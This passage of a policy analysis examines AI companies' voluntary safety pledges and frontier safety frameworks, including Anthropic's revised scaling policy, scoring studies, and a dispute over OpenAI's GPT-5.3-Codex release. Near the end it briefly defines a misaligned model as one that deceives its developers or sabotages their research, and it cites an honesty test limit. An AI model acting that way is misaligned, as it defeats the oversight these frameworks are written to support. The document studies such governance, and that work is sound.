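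Palantir then went through the eight commitments and indicated where it had little to do. On protecting unreleased model weights, for example, it reported "limited exposure". Sixteen months after it signed, readers could tell roughly which provisions mattered to its business. The September text recognizes that companies' responsibilities differ by role, but it doesn't match roles to provisions. Its scope clause also fits companies like Palantir badly, because a signatory that had never produced a model would have nothing to compare its first one with.

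The EU's AI Pact deals with this problem by letting companies choose their commitments beyond three core ones (a governance strategy, a survey of high-risk systems and AI training for staff). The EU AI Office may publish what else each company picks. Under a similar pledge in 2023, Palantir could have left out the provision on model weights, and a published list of its commitments would have shown the omission.

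Choosing from a list therefore leaves a clearer record of what each company accepts, though not of what it does. Critics can, however, hold each White House signatory to all eight commitments. Inflection, for example, could not reply that it had never agreed to work on watermarks.

### After the change of administration

Companies "intend" the White House commitments to remain in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, so the commitments don't depend on who is president. The law firm DWT expected binding American rules to take time, and wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments would provide some accountability in the meantime.

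Each company can judge for itself when that period ends. A signatory could argue that California's new law had replaced the commitments on testing and public reports, and a critic could answer that a law about safety frameworks does not cover watermarking.

The question came up in practice in March 2025, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments. His statement is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not withdrawn, but it doesn't show how the company interpreted any particular provision. Amazon's reply to the Brennan Center is weaker evidence. Eight days after the new president took office, Schrantz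 wrote that Amazon continued to invest in line with the commitments, but the Brennan Center had asked about progress, not whether the pledge still applied.

The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments also signed the Seoul text, in which they promised to implement "current best practices". The text lists eight such practices, which match the White House commitments one for one. If one of these companies let the White House pledge lapse, it would still have promised the same practices in Seoul, so the lapse may matter less than it seems.

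Anthropic keeps a page, updated in July 2026, on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Most sections describe a set of practices and end with labels naming related pledges, such as the G7 code or the Seoul commitments. The labels don't identify individual provisions, so readers can see that a practice relates to the Seoul commitments but not which of their eight paragraphs it is meant to satisfy. None of the labels mentions the 2023 White House commitments, although this omission doesn't mean that Anthropic has withdrawn from them.

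### The pledges of 2025 and 2026

Some later pledges have little to do with severe risks. The White House's 2025 Pledge to America's Youth concerns education. In New Delhi in February 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon promised to publish anonymized findings on how people use their AI. The deadline is the next summit, which Switzerland plans to host in 2027, according to The Asia Group's *India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* (2026). Companies may share the data directly or through international collaborations (Kumar, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, 2026). In 2027, readers should be able to check whether each company has published something.

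The promise to test AI systems in more languages is looser. It preserves "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). That flexibility covers how companies test, not whether they do, and changing science can justify it. But the press accounts mention no minimum number of languages, so one new test might be enough to meet the promise.

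Interviewed for *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of these had reached the official outcome. The firmest wording in New Delhi concerned usage data. In Seoul, too, the promise with a deadline was to publish a document. Companies may accept deadlines most readily when they only have to publish something, though two pledges are not much evidence.

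In August 2026 the White House showed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies a draft framework for reviewing frontier models before release. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that officials had no plans to publish the text. Semafor added that officials still planned a public event to promote the framework, and that some in the industry feared companies that had not been briefed would not opt in because they knew too little about it.

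If a signatory to the eight White House commitments does not specify which ones it accepts, readers can at least list the possibilities. They could not do so for a company that announced it had joined the unpublished framework. Even if the company and the government knew exactly what it had accepted, everyone else would know only that it had joined.

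## How company safety frameworks hedge

Companies that sign a joint pledge all accept the same qualifiers, including ones that some of them may not have wanted. Each company writes its own frontier safety framework, so the framework's wording is better evidence of what that company is prepared to promise.

METR identified nine common elements in the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the framework, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit to tests that bring out everything a model can do. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have all nine elements. xAI's lacks conditions for halting development,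 tests of full capability and a timetable for testing.

METR credits both Microsoft and Google DeepMind with conditions for halting, but the two companies promise very different things. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. In the passage METR quotes, Google DeepMind says it will consider a model acceptable "if, for example," safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. The passage contains no promise to stop work on a model that fails, and "for example" allows a model to pass in other ways.

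The Anthropic row below follows the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The other rows use wording that METR quoted in December 2025, which some companies may have revised since.

| Developer | What it says it will do | Softer wording | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hold back a model above its "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Its safety advisory group can "recommend" more safeguards | The CEO or the CEO's delegate, who may accept remaining risk |
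| Google DeepMind | Accept a model's risk if safeguards meet certain conditions | The conditions are examples, and the security levels are "recommended" | Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Stop development above its critical threshold if it can't mitigate the risk | Reduce risk "to the extent possible" | Meta |
| Microsoft | Pause if it can't "sufficiently mitigate" a risk | Phased release "as appropriate" | Microsoft, using qualitative thresholds |
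| xAI | Deploy only models that stay within two numerical limits | Thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" | xAI, using test scores |
| Anthropic | Keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, and report on risk every three to six months | Expects to meet two of its four sets of recommendations to the industry | The CEO and a designated officer, and in some cases the board |

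Anthropic lists its recommendations for other developers in a separate column. Google DeepMind also makes recommendations, but it may accept a model that falls short of a recommended security level if it judges the model's security adequate for other reasons, such as being on par with the security of other models with similar capabilities.

### Thresholds and what they compare a model with

A threshold for how much a model helps people do harm needs a baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, as quoted by METR, measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so if a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, OpenAI's next model with the same ability still crosses the threshold. If the baseline were whatever was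 already on the market, OpenAI's model would add almost nothing and would not cross the threshold.

Meta's baseline is less clear. Its thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If "uniquely" means that no other company's model offers the same help, one careless release by a rival could bring Meta's model back under the threshold. If the comparison is instead with what people can do without AI, the rival's release would not affect whether Meta's model meets the threshold.

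Meta can also revise its thresholds after a model has crossed one. When a model appears to make a catastrophic scenario possible, Meta pauses development and investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds new scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again. This is sensible up to a point, because an attacker may still lack materials or skilled people even if the model passes a laboratory test of dangerous capability. But it also means that the company revises its thresholds while knowing which model they would stop.

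xAI has the most exact thresholds of the six. A model may answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Anyone with the scores can apply these limits, but they aren't strict, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. And xAI introduces its thresholds as ones it "may utilize". Microsoft does the reverse, with a firm promise to pause and thresholds that it deliberately keeps qualitative to preserve flexibility.

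### Anthropic's first if-then commitments

Anthropic's policy of September 2023, the first framework of its kind, defined levels of capability and matched each with a set of protections called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the matching protections were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

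Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, traces it through the policy's versions. At first, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version made the condition much more ordinary. Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

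Anthropic also loosened the details behind the promise. According to the changelog in version 3.4, the October 2024 revision replaced two numerical testing rules with general requirements. One had reserved 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities, and the other had required a sixfold buffer before a threshold. The same revision extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic said that specific methods go out of date and frequent deadlines had crowded out better tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below.

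### What version 3.0 made clear

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole safety policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a table with columns for capability thresholds, the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
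|---|---|---|
| Pausing if risks are too high | Promised, with an exception in a footnote | Promised only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Current (ASL-3) protections | Required | Kept whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a later level, but never clearly defined | Recommended to the industry |
| A case that the risks of automated AI research are acceptable | Promised | Recommended to the industry |
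| Reports on the overall level of risk | Not required | Every three to six months |
| Goals for future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A public Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

The third row covers protecting future models against theft by governments. In 2025 a reader could believe that Anthropic had promised this protection, but the standard was not clearly defined, and the footnote might have released the company from it. Since February 2026, it has been clear that Anthropic recommends this level of security but does not promise it. Like the invented company Birch, Anthropic now names its exceptions, but those exceptions include its most demanding safeguards.

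In the column of company plans, "will" can introduce either a commitment or a goal, and readers have to look elsewhere to find out which. The list for automated research begins with "We will", followed by items such as completing "moonshot" security projects and keeping logs of all critical development work. According to a footnote, the column summarizes commitments from elsewhere, including the Roadmap. The moonshot projects are a Roadmap goal, and Anthropic may change those goals, although it says it will try not to weaken one merely because it can't meet it.

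### The dispute over dropping the pause

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one developer can't control the total risk. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also gave as reasons that the highest security standards aren't currently possible and that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely.

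Karnofsky argued that when crossing a threshold could force a ruinous delay, a company's staff have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the work of the Midas Project, Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

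Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to like it better. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which by its own reasoning would make things worse. It could keep the promise and later use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also point out that the company lowered none of its existing protections.

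But their case for candor doesn't settle how much Anthropic had to drop. They suggest that it could have promised minimum spending or staffing for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it released models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have forced it to stop while its rivals continued. They also worry that other companies will cite the update to justify weakening their own promises without adding anything in return. They think a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

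One critic, Gallagher, instead takes Karnofsky's account as confirmation that companies can't both write safety rules and judge their own performance under commercial pressure. She cites a 2024 forecast by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. In her view, Anthropic's original requirements were sound but failed because they applied only to Anthropic, so the remedy is outside standards that bind every developer. Anthropic also writes that third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, so the two sides differ mainly over what a company owes the public until then.

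Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding and failed to correct them, and that readers might reasonably trust its new promises less. Some critics go further and say the old promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. A clearer text can't restore Anthropic's credibility by itself, but it does make the next broken promise easier to identify.

### Duties that depend on competitors

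Version 3.4 still contains two duties to delay, both in an appendix about competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is instead strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model also has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match their overall risk reduction and delay until it does. In a third clause, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs about the same, but not necessarily a delay.

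The old exception and the new duty to match competitors differ when nobody knows what a rival is doing, though they look like mirror images. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals reach the threshold at about the same time, so nobody has a significant lead.

| What Anthropic knows about the three rivals | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| All three have strong safeguards | Anthropic must keep to its own standard | Anthropic must match theirs |
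| One clearly does not | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Two do, and the third is unclear | Anthropic must keep to its own standard | No duty to delay |

The last row matters most because Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. One secretive competitor is enough to create that uncertainty. Under the old rule, the duty stayed in place unless the company found that a rival lacked equivalent protections. Now the duty doesn't apply when the company is uncertain, although Anthropic says it will use its best judgment.

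Every condition in the appendix also depends on Anthropic's own assessment of its rivals. To show that the company had broken one of these promises, an outsider would need to know both what it did and what evidence it had about its rivals.

### Who may change and interpret the policy

Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

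Anthropic's safety framework has had nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of the recent changes added safeguards. In April the trust gained the power to request outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Since July Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in its public reports. But the July version also narrowed the requirement to show unredacted reports to employees, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

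The threshold for automated research also changed. Version 3.0 defined it as a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) then explained in its update log that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, since some readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Under the July version, the threshold is met if the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubled pace that is plausibly due in large part to automation. If ordinary progress multiplies the effective resources behind AI by nine in a year, a doubled pace multiplies them by 81.

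### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

Even with this definition, it was hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. Both figures can be right, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

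On 10 November, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the pace of research.

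The policy still has a gap. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold, but a rate of progress not tied to a particular model can now meet that threshold. The duties to delay and the requirement to have an outsider review heavily redacted risk reports both depend on whether Anthropic has a highly capable model or will soon have one. The filing didn't include the future models' names or when Anthropic expected them, so readers can't tell whether any of these duties has begun.

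The announcement is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument about incentives, because Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold after doing so no longer triggered an automatic pause. But the statement appeared in a document for investors, where omitting a material risk can have legal consequences, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's policy page or in its newsroom. The policy change may therefore have had little influence on the announcement.

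On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had said in April that it could pause even when its policy didn't require it to. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as voluntary ones that "we hope to formalize over time". On 2 December, the newest version of the policy listed by Anthropic (2026) was still the one from July. Unless one of the competitor clauses applies, Anthropic could resume releases at any time without departing from its framework.

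### A second framework for California

Anthropic also has a separate, legally binding document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published this on 19 December 2025 to comply with California's law, which took effect less than two weeks later and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Anthropic had given a different impression when it supported the bill. It wrote then that the law's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed, and its first example was the Responsible Scaling Policy.

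Gallagher of the Midas Project objects that Anthropic's detailed policy isn't legally binding, while its binding one, the compliance framework, is vague and discretionary. She says the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed it, because it is so easy to follow.

Anthropic says its compliance framework describes how it assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework also covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic says the document "explains our approach to mitigations", and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) likewise reported that the plan describes mitigation efforts. Neither description settles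 whether Gallagher is right, because a company can explain its approach without promising to apply any particular safeguard. A sentence in the framework that ties a tier of risk to an action Anthropic must take would settle the question.

The binding compliance framework covers more kinds of danger than the voluntary policy, even if the critics are right that it requires less action on them. Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories and removed its references to cyber operations. The compliance framework covers all three.

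Anthropic says it keeps two documents because they have different purposes. The compliance framework meets legal requirements, while the voluntary policy sets out what Anthropic believes best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" those requirements. This reasoning has some merit, because if every ambitious goal became enforceable once published, careful lawyers would advise against publishing any. But the same reasoning gives each developer a motive to put its firmest promises in whichever document the state can't enforce. Anthropic could reduce the suspicion that it is doing this by marking each provision in the voluntary policy that also appears in the compliance framework.

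## What scoring studies can and cannot measure

Anyone who grades companies on their safety promises first has to decide what the companies promised. If a company hasn't said which provisions bind it, the grader has to choose them, and that choice can affect the grade more than anything the company did.

### One company under three readings

Suppose a company called Cedar follows its five-provision pledge "where applicable" and releases a chatbot and a small translation model in the same year. Outside experts test the chatbot and Cedar publishes the results within 30 days, but it does neither for the translator. Forty employees can copy the models' weights. Before its release, the chatbot crosses the danger threshold, and Cedar announces that it is delaying the release until safeguards are ready. Later the translator garbles a hospital's dosage instructions, and Cedar does not report this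 serious incident to anyone.

A provision excused by "where applicable" counts as met. On a strict reading, the phrase excuses nothing. On a middle reading, it excuses small models from testing and publication. On a lenient reading, Cedar decides what applies, and Cedar thinks the incident was the hospital's responsibility.

| Provision | What Cedar did | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
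| 1. Outside testing | Chatbot only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Results within 30 days | Chatbot only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. At most fifty people can copy weights | Forty can | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Incident report within 72 hours | No report | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Hold back dangerous models | Held the chatbot back | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 40% | 80% | 100% |

These scores assume that the scorer knows all the relevant facts. If Cedar has never disclosed how many people can copy its weights, and the hospital has said nothing either, a scorer who takes the middle reading gives Cedar a zero on provision 3, for lack of evidence, and a one on provision 4, because there seems to have been nothing to report. The total is still 80%, but only because the two errors cancel out.

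### Eight commitments as thirty questions

Wang and colleagues faced the same choices when they scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and wrote criteria for meeting them. For example, a company "empowers" its trust and safety team if it identifies such a team and its documents show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to address risks. They counted only evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, which ruled out leaks and press reports.

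OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple came last at 13%. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 52% in the abstract on the proceedings' website, but the paper published there has 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. The 53.3% matches the score table in the preprint, where the companies together earn 256 of 480 possible points.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero, according to the abstract. The table in the preprint by Wang and colleagues gives an average of 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has none of the three available points in the abstract's count and all three in the table. Palantir had told the Brennan Center that it had little exposure in this area, so a company to which the provision hardly matters can move the industry average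 by six percentage points.

The scorers read the pledge strictly when they scored each company's flagship model, since the July 2023 text arguably covered only models ahead of the whole industry. They were more lenient on watermarking, and treated that commitment as met if a company made no models that produce sound or images. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, including Inflection, which told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system. Inflection's score and its statement can both be right, presumably because the commitment doesn't cover text.

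Only eight of the sixteen companies developed sound or image models. The other eight earned 32 watermarking points between them. If the scorers had treated all 32 as failures, the overall average would have dropped from 53% to 47%. Leaving those points out of the calculation would have made it 50%.

The ranking also depends on weighting. Google scores higher than Microsoft (77% to 73%) if every indicator counts equally, but lower (72% to 74%) if every commitment counts equally.

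Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 entries, or 76%. Random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, since roughly half the final scores were ones. The full team settled the other 117 entries by discussion. The average would be 24 points higher if all of these had been settled in the companies' favor than if all had been settled against them. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core source of the disagreements.

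Companies also disagreed with the scorers. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about what its models could and couldn't do, but the scorers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. The commitment's phrase "among companies and governments" supports the scorers' reading, though it doesn't explicitly exclude publication.

Some patterns probably hold despite these doubts. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership helped companies earn one indicator, but that is worth only about three percentage points.

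Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The details could go in an appendix to keep the main text readable. They also recommend matching commitments to each company's role, which would have removed the unearned points for watermarking. A 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse did this by giving Meta and Microsoft different obligations.

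### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero on an indicator when they found no public evidence good enough to show that the company had met it. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score badly if it did not disclose what it had done.

If everything the companies published is true, each score is roughly the minimum share of indicators a company met. OpenAI would then have met between 83% and 100% of the indicators, and Apple between 13% and 100%. Apple probably didn't do better than OpenAI, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

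Even the minimum is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for constructive steps when its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Under another reading of "protecting children", Meta would not have earned that point.

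Companies can best justify silence about the security of model weights, because a detailed account of their defenses could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that each indicator on this subject had been met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without harm. This argument is persuasive for disclosing that a company has a program to detect insider threats, but less so for disclosing how the program works.

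Giving zero for silence encourages disclosure, because companies can raise their scores by publishing more. If scorers skipped whatever a company didn't disclose, the best strategy would be to publish only good news. But giving zero for silence also mixes openness and conduct in one score, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

Other scorers have also marked companies down for omissions. In an earlier scorecard of safety policies, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. Amazon lost points partly because its safety policy didn't mention risk management. In its July 2025 round, the nonprofit SaferAI rated companies' safety frameworks on a scale where 0% meant that a framework didn't mention a principle at all, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

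A scorer can also leave out a question when companies disclose too little to answer it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card that the nonprofit issues twice a year, does not grade what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The index instead covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This avoids counting missing information as failure, but a company that protects its weights poorly also loses no points for it.

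The index's reviewers did not all treat silence the same way. When they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted the absence of reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. An absence of reports is weak evidence of good conduct at a company with no clear channel for reporting. Cedar also got its point for the hidden incident because there were no reports.

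### Scoring the documents

Scorers can avoid guessing at hidden conduct by grading only what a company has written. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published safety frameworks this way for SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria based on practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the 2026 revision of their study, scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%.

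The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so these scores are lower than they would be if measured against current practice. Anthropic's 34% is two-thirds of the 51% a company could reach by copying the best provisions of its peers. That 51% is an average, and the same provisions would earn 75% on risk governance but only 28% on analyzing and evaluating risk, which includes defining how much risk is acceptable.

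Stelling and colleagues give fewer marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", so their scores partly measure whether a company has specified its promises. But the scale is coarse, going from 25% to 50% to 75%. On halting development, OpenAI and xAI both scored 50%, though OpenAI commits to halt at its critical threshold but doesn't address withdrawing models already in use, while xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. Microsoft scored no more than 25%, although METR quotes a promise to pause from its framework. Ranking the three companies by whether they have bound themselves might give quite a different order.

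Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or determine whether it has done what it promised. They suggest that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

A company can have a good safety framework and still behave poorly. xAI's framework included a commitment to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report those results. Scoring only the framework gives a company credit for a promise and deducts nothing if the company breaks it. It also penalizes a careful company that writes little down.

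A company can earn marks for having a provision even if the provision is poor. For example, it might define a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or promise an audit by people who lack the necessary expertise.

Amazon's results show that scores depend heavily on the choice of document and rubric. Amazon scored highest of the twelve on preventing model theft, at 74%, partly because it provided nearly three pages of detail that named specific encryption standards. Wang and colleagues gave it one point out of three for the security of model weights. These results don't conflict, because the studies used different evidence and addressed different questions, but a reader who saw only one of them would think the matter more settled than it is.

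Companies may also learn to write for the rubric. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati technology group G42 with its framework. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its framework may be better than theirs, but it may also have benefited from advice by people who knew what the scorers would look for.

Document scores also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the policy's marks for promising to pause are based on wording that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

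### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute combines documents with evidence of conduct. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3 (a C+), and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

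Anthropic had scored 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), so its overall result hardly changed. But its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− over the period in which it dropped its promise to pause. The reviewers had noticed the change, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also credited the framework's detailed definitions and its provisions for outside review. A single grade for both clarity and strength can go up when a company explains more clearly that it is promising less. (The panel had also gained a member, which may account for some of the change.)

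A company can raise its grade just by signing a pledge. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no published framework but received some credit in that area for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". The credit was too small to lift any of the four above a D−, but they received it without specifying their adherence.

The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a survey, in which they can disclose practices they haven't published. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026. xAI didn't, for the first time since the index began, and its overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. It is hard to tell how much not answering contributed to the drop, because the institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and reviewers criticized xAI over reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of minors.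 The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

For all their differences, the three sets of scores put companies in a similar order.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Framework text, 2026 revision | Safety index, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
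| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | 0.65 |

OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in all three scorecards. They may be the most careful companies, or they may publish the most, since the scores depend heavily on what companies publish.

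### What an outside check could add

Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a careful company with a thin framework from a careless one with a detailed framework. More scorecards built from public documents won't solve this problem. There is reason to think both kinds of company exist, since the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) found that companies' implementation of their frameworks "can be mixed".

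The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. They thought the payments OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer outside testers limit the testers' independence. According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the twelve frameworks contains a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. G42 commits to yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework, similar to Anthropic's outside review of its procedures.

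An auditor with access to Cedar's records could count the people who can copy its weights and correct the zero on provision 3. The auditor would also find the unreported incident, but would still have to decide what "where applicable" means before scoring it.

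## Disputes in which the wording was tested

Critics have accused several AI companies of ignoring their own safety frameworks, and the companies have had to explain how they interpret the wording. Sometimes a company replies that the provision at issue doesn't cover the model (a disputed scope), or that it does but the condition for acting hadn't arisen (a disputed trigger). A company may also concede that it fell short (an admitted breach) or point out that it had already rewritten the provision (a changed rule).

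### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. A High model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for flaws worth exploiting. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either. But the model was the first to reach the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, and it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for the previous Codex model. OpenAI could not rule out High capability, so as a precaution it assumed the model had reached that level.

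A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards that classification requires. One entry for High cybersecurity capability begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". It applies to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model inside OpenAI. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

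The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the group considered this a breach of California's law on safety frameworks.

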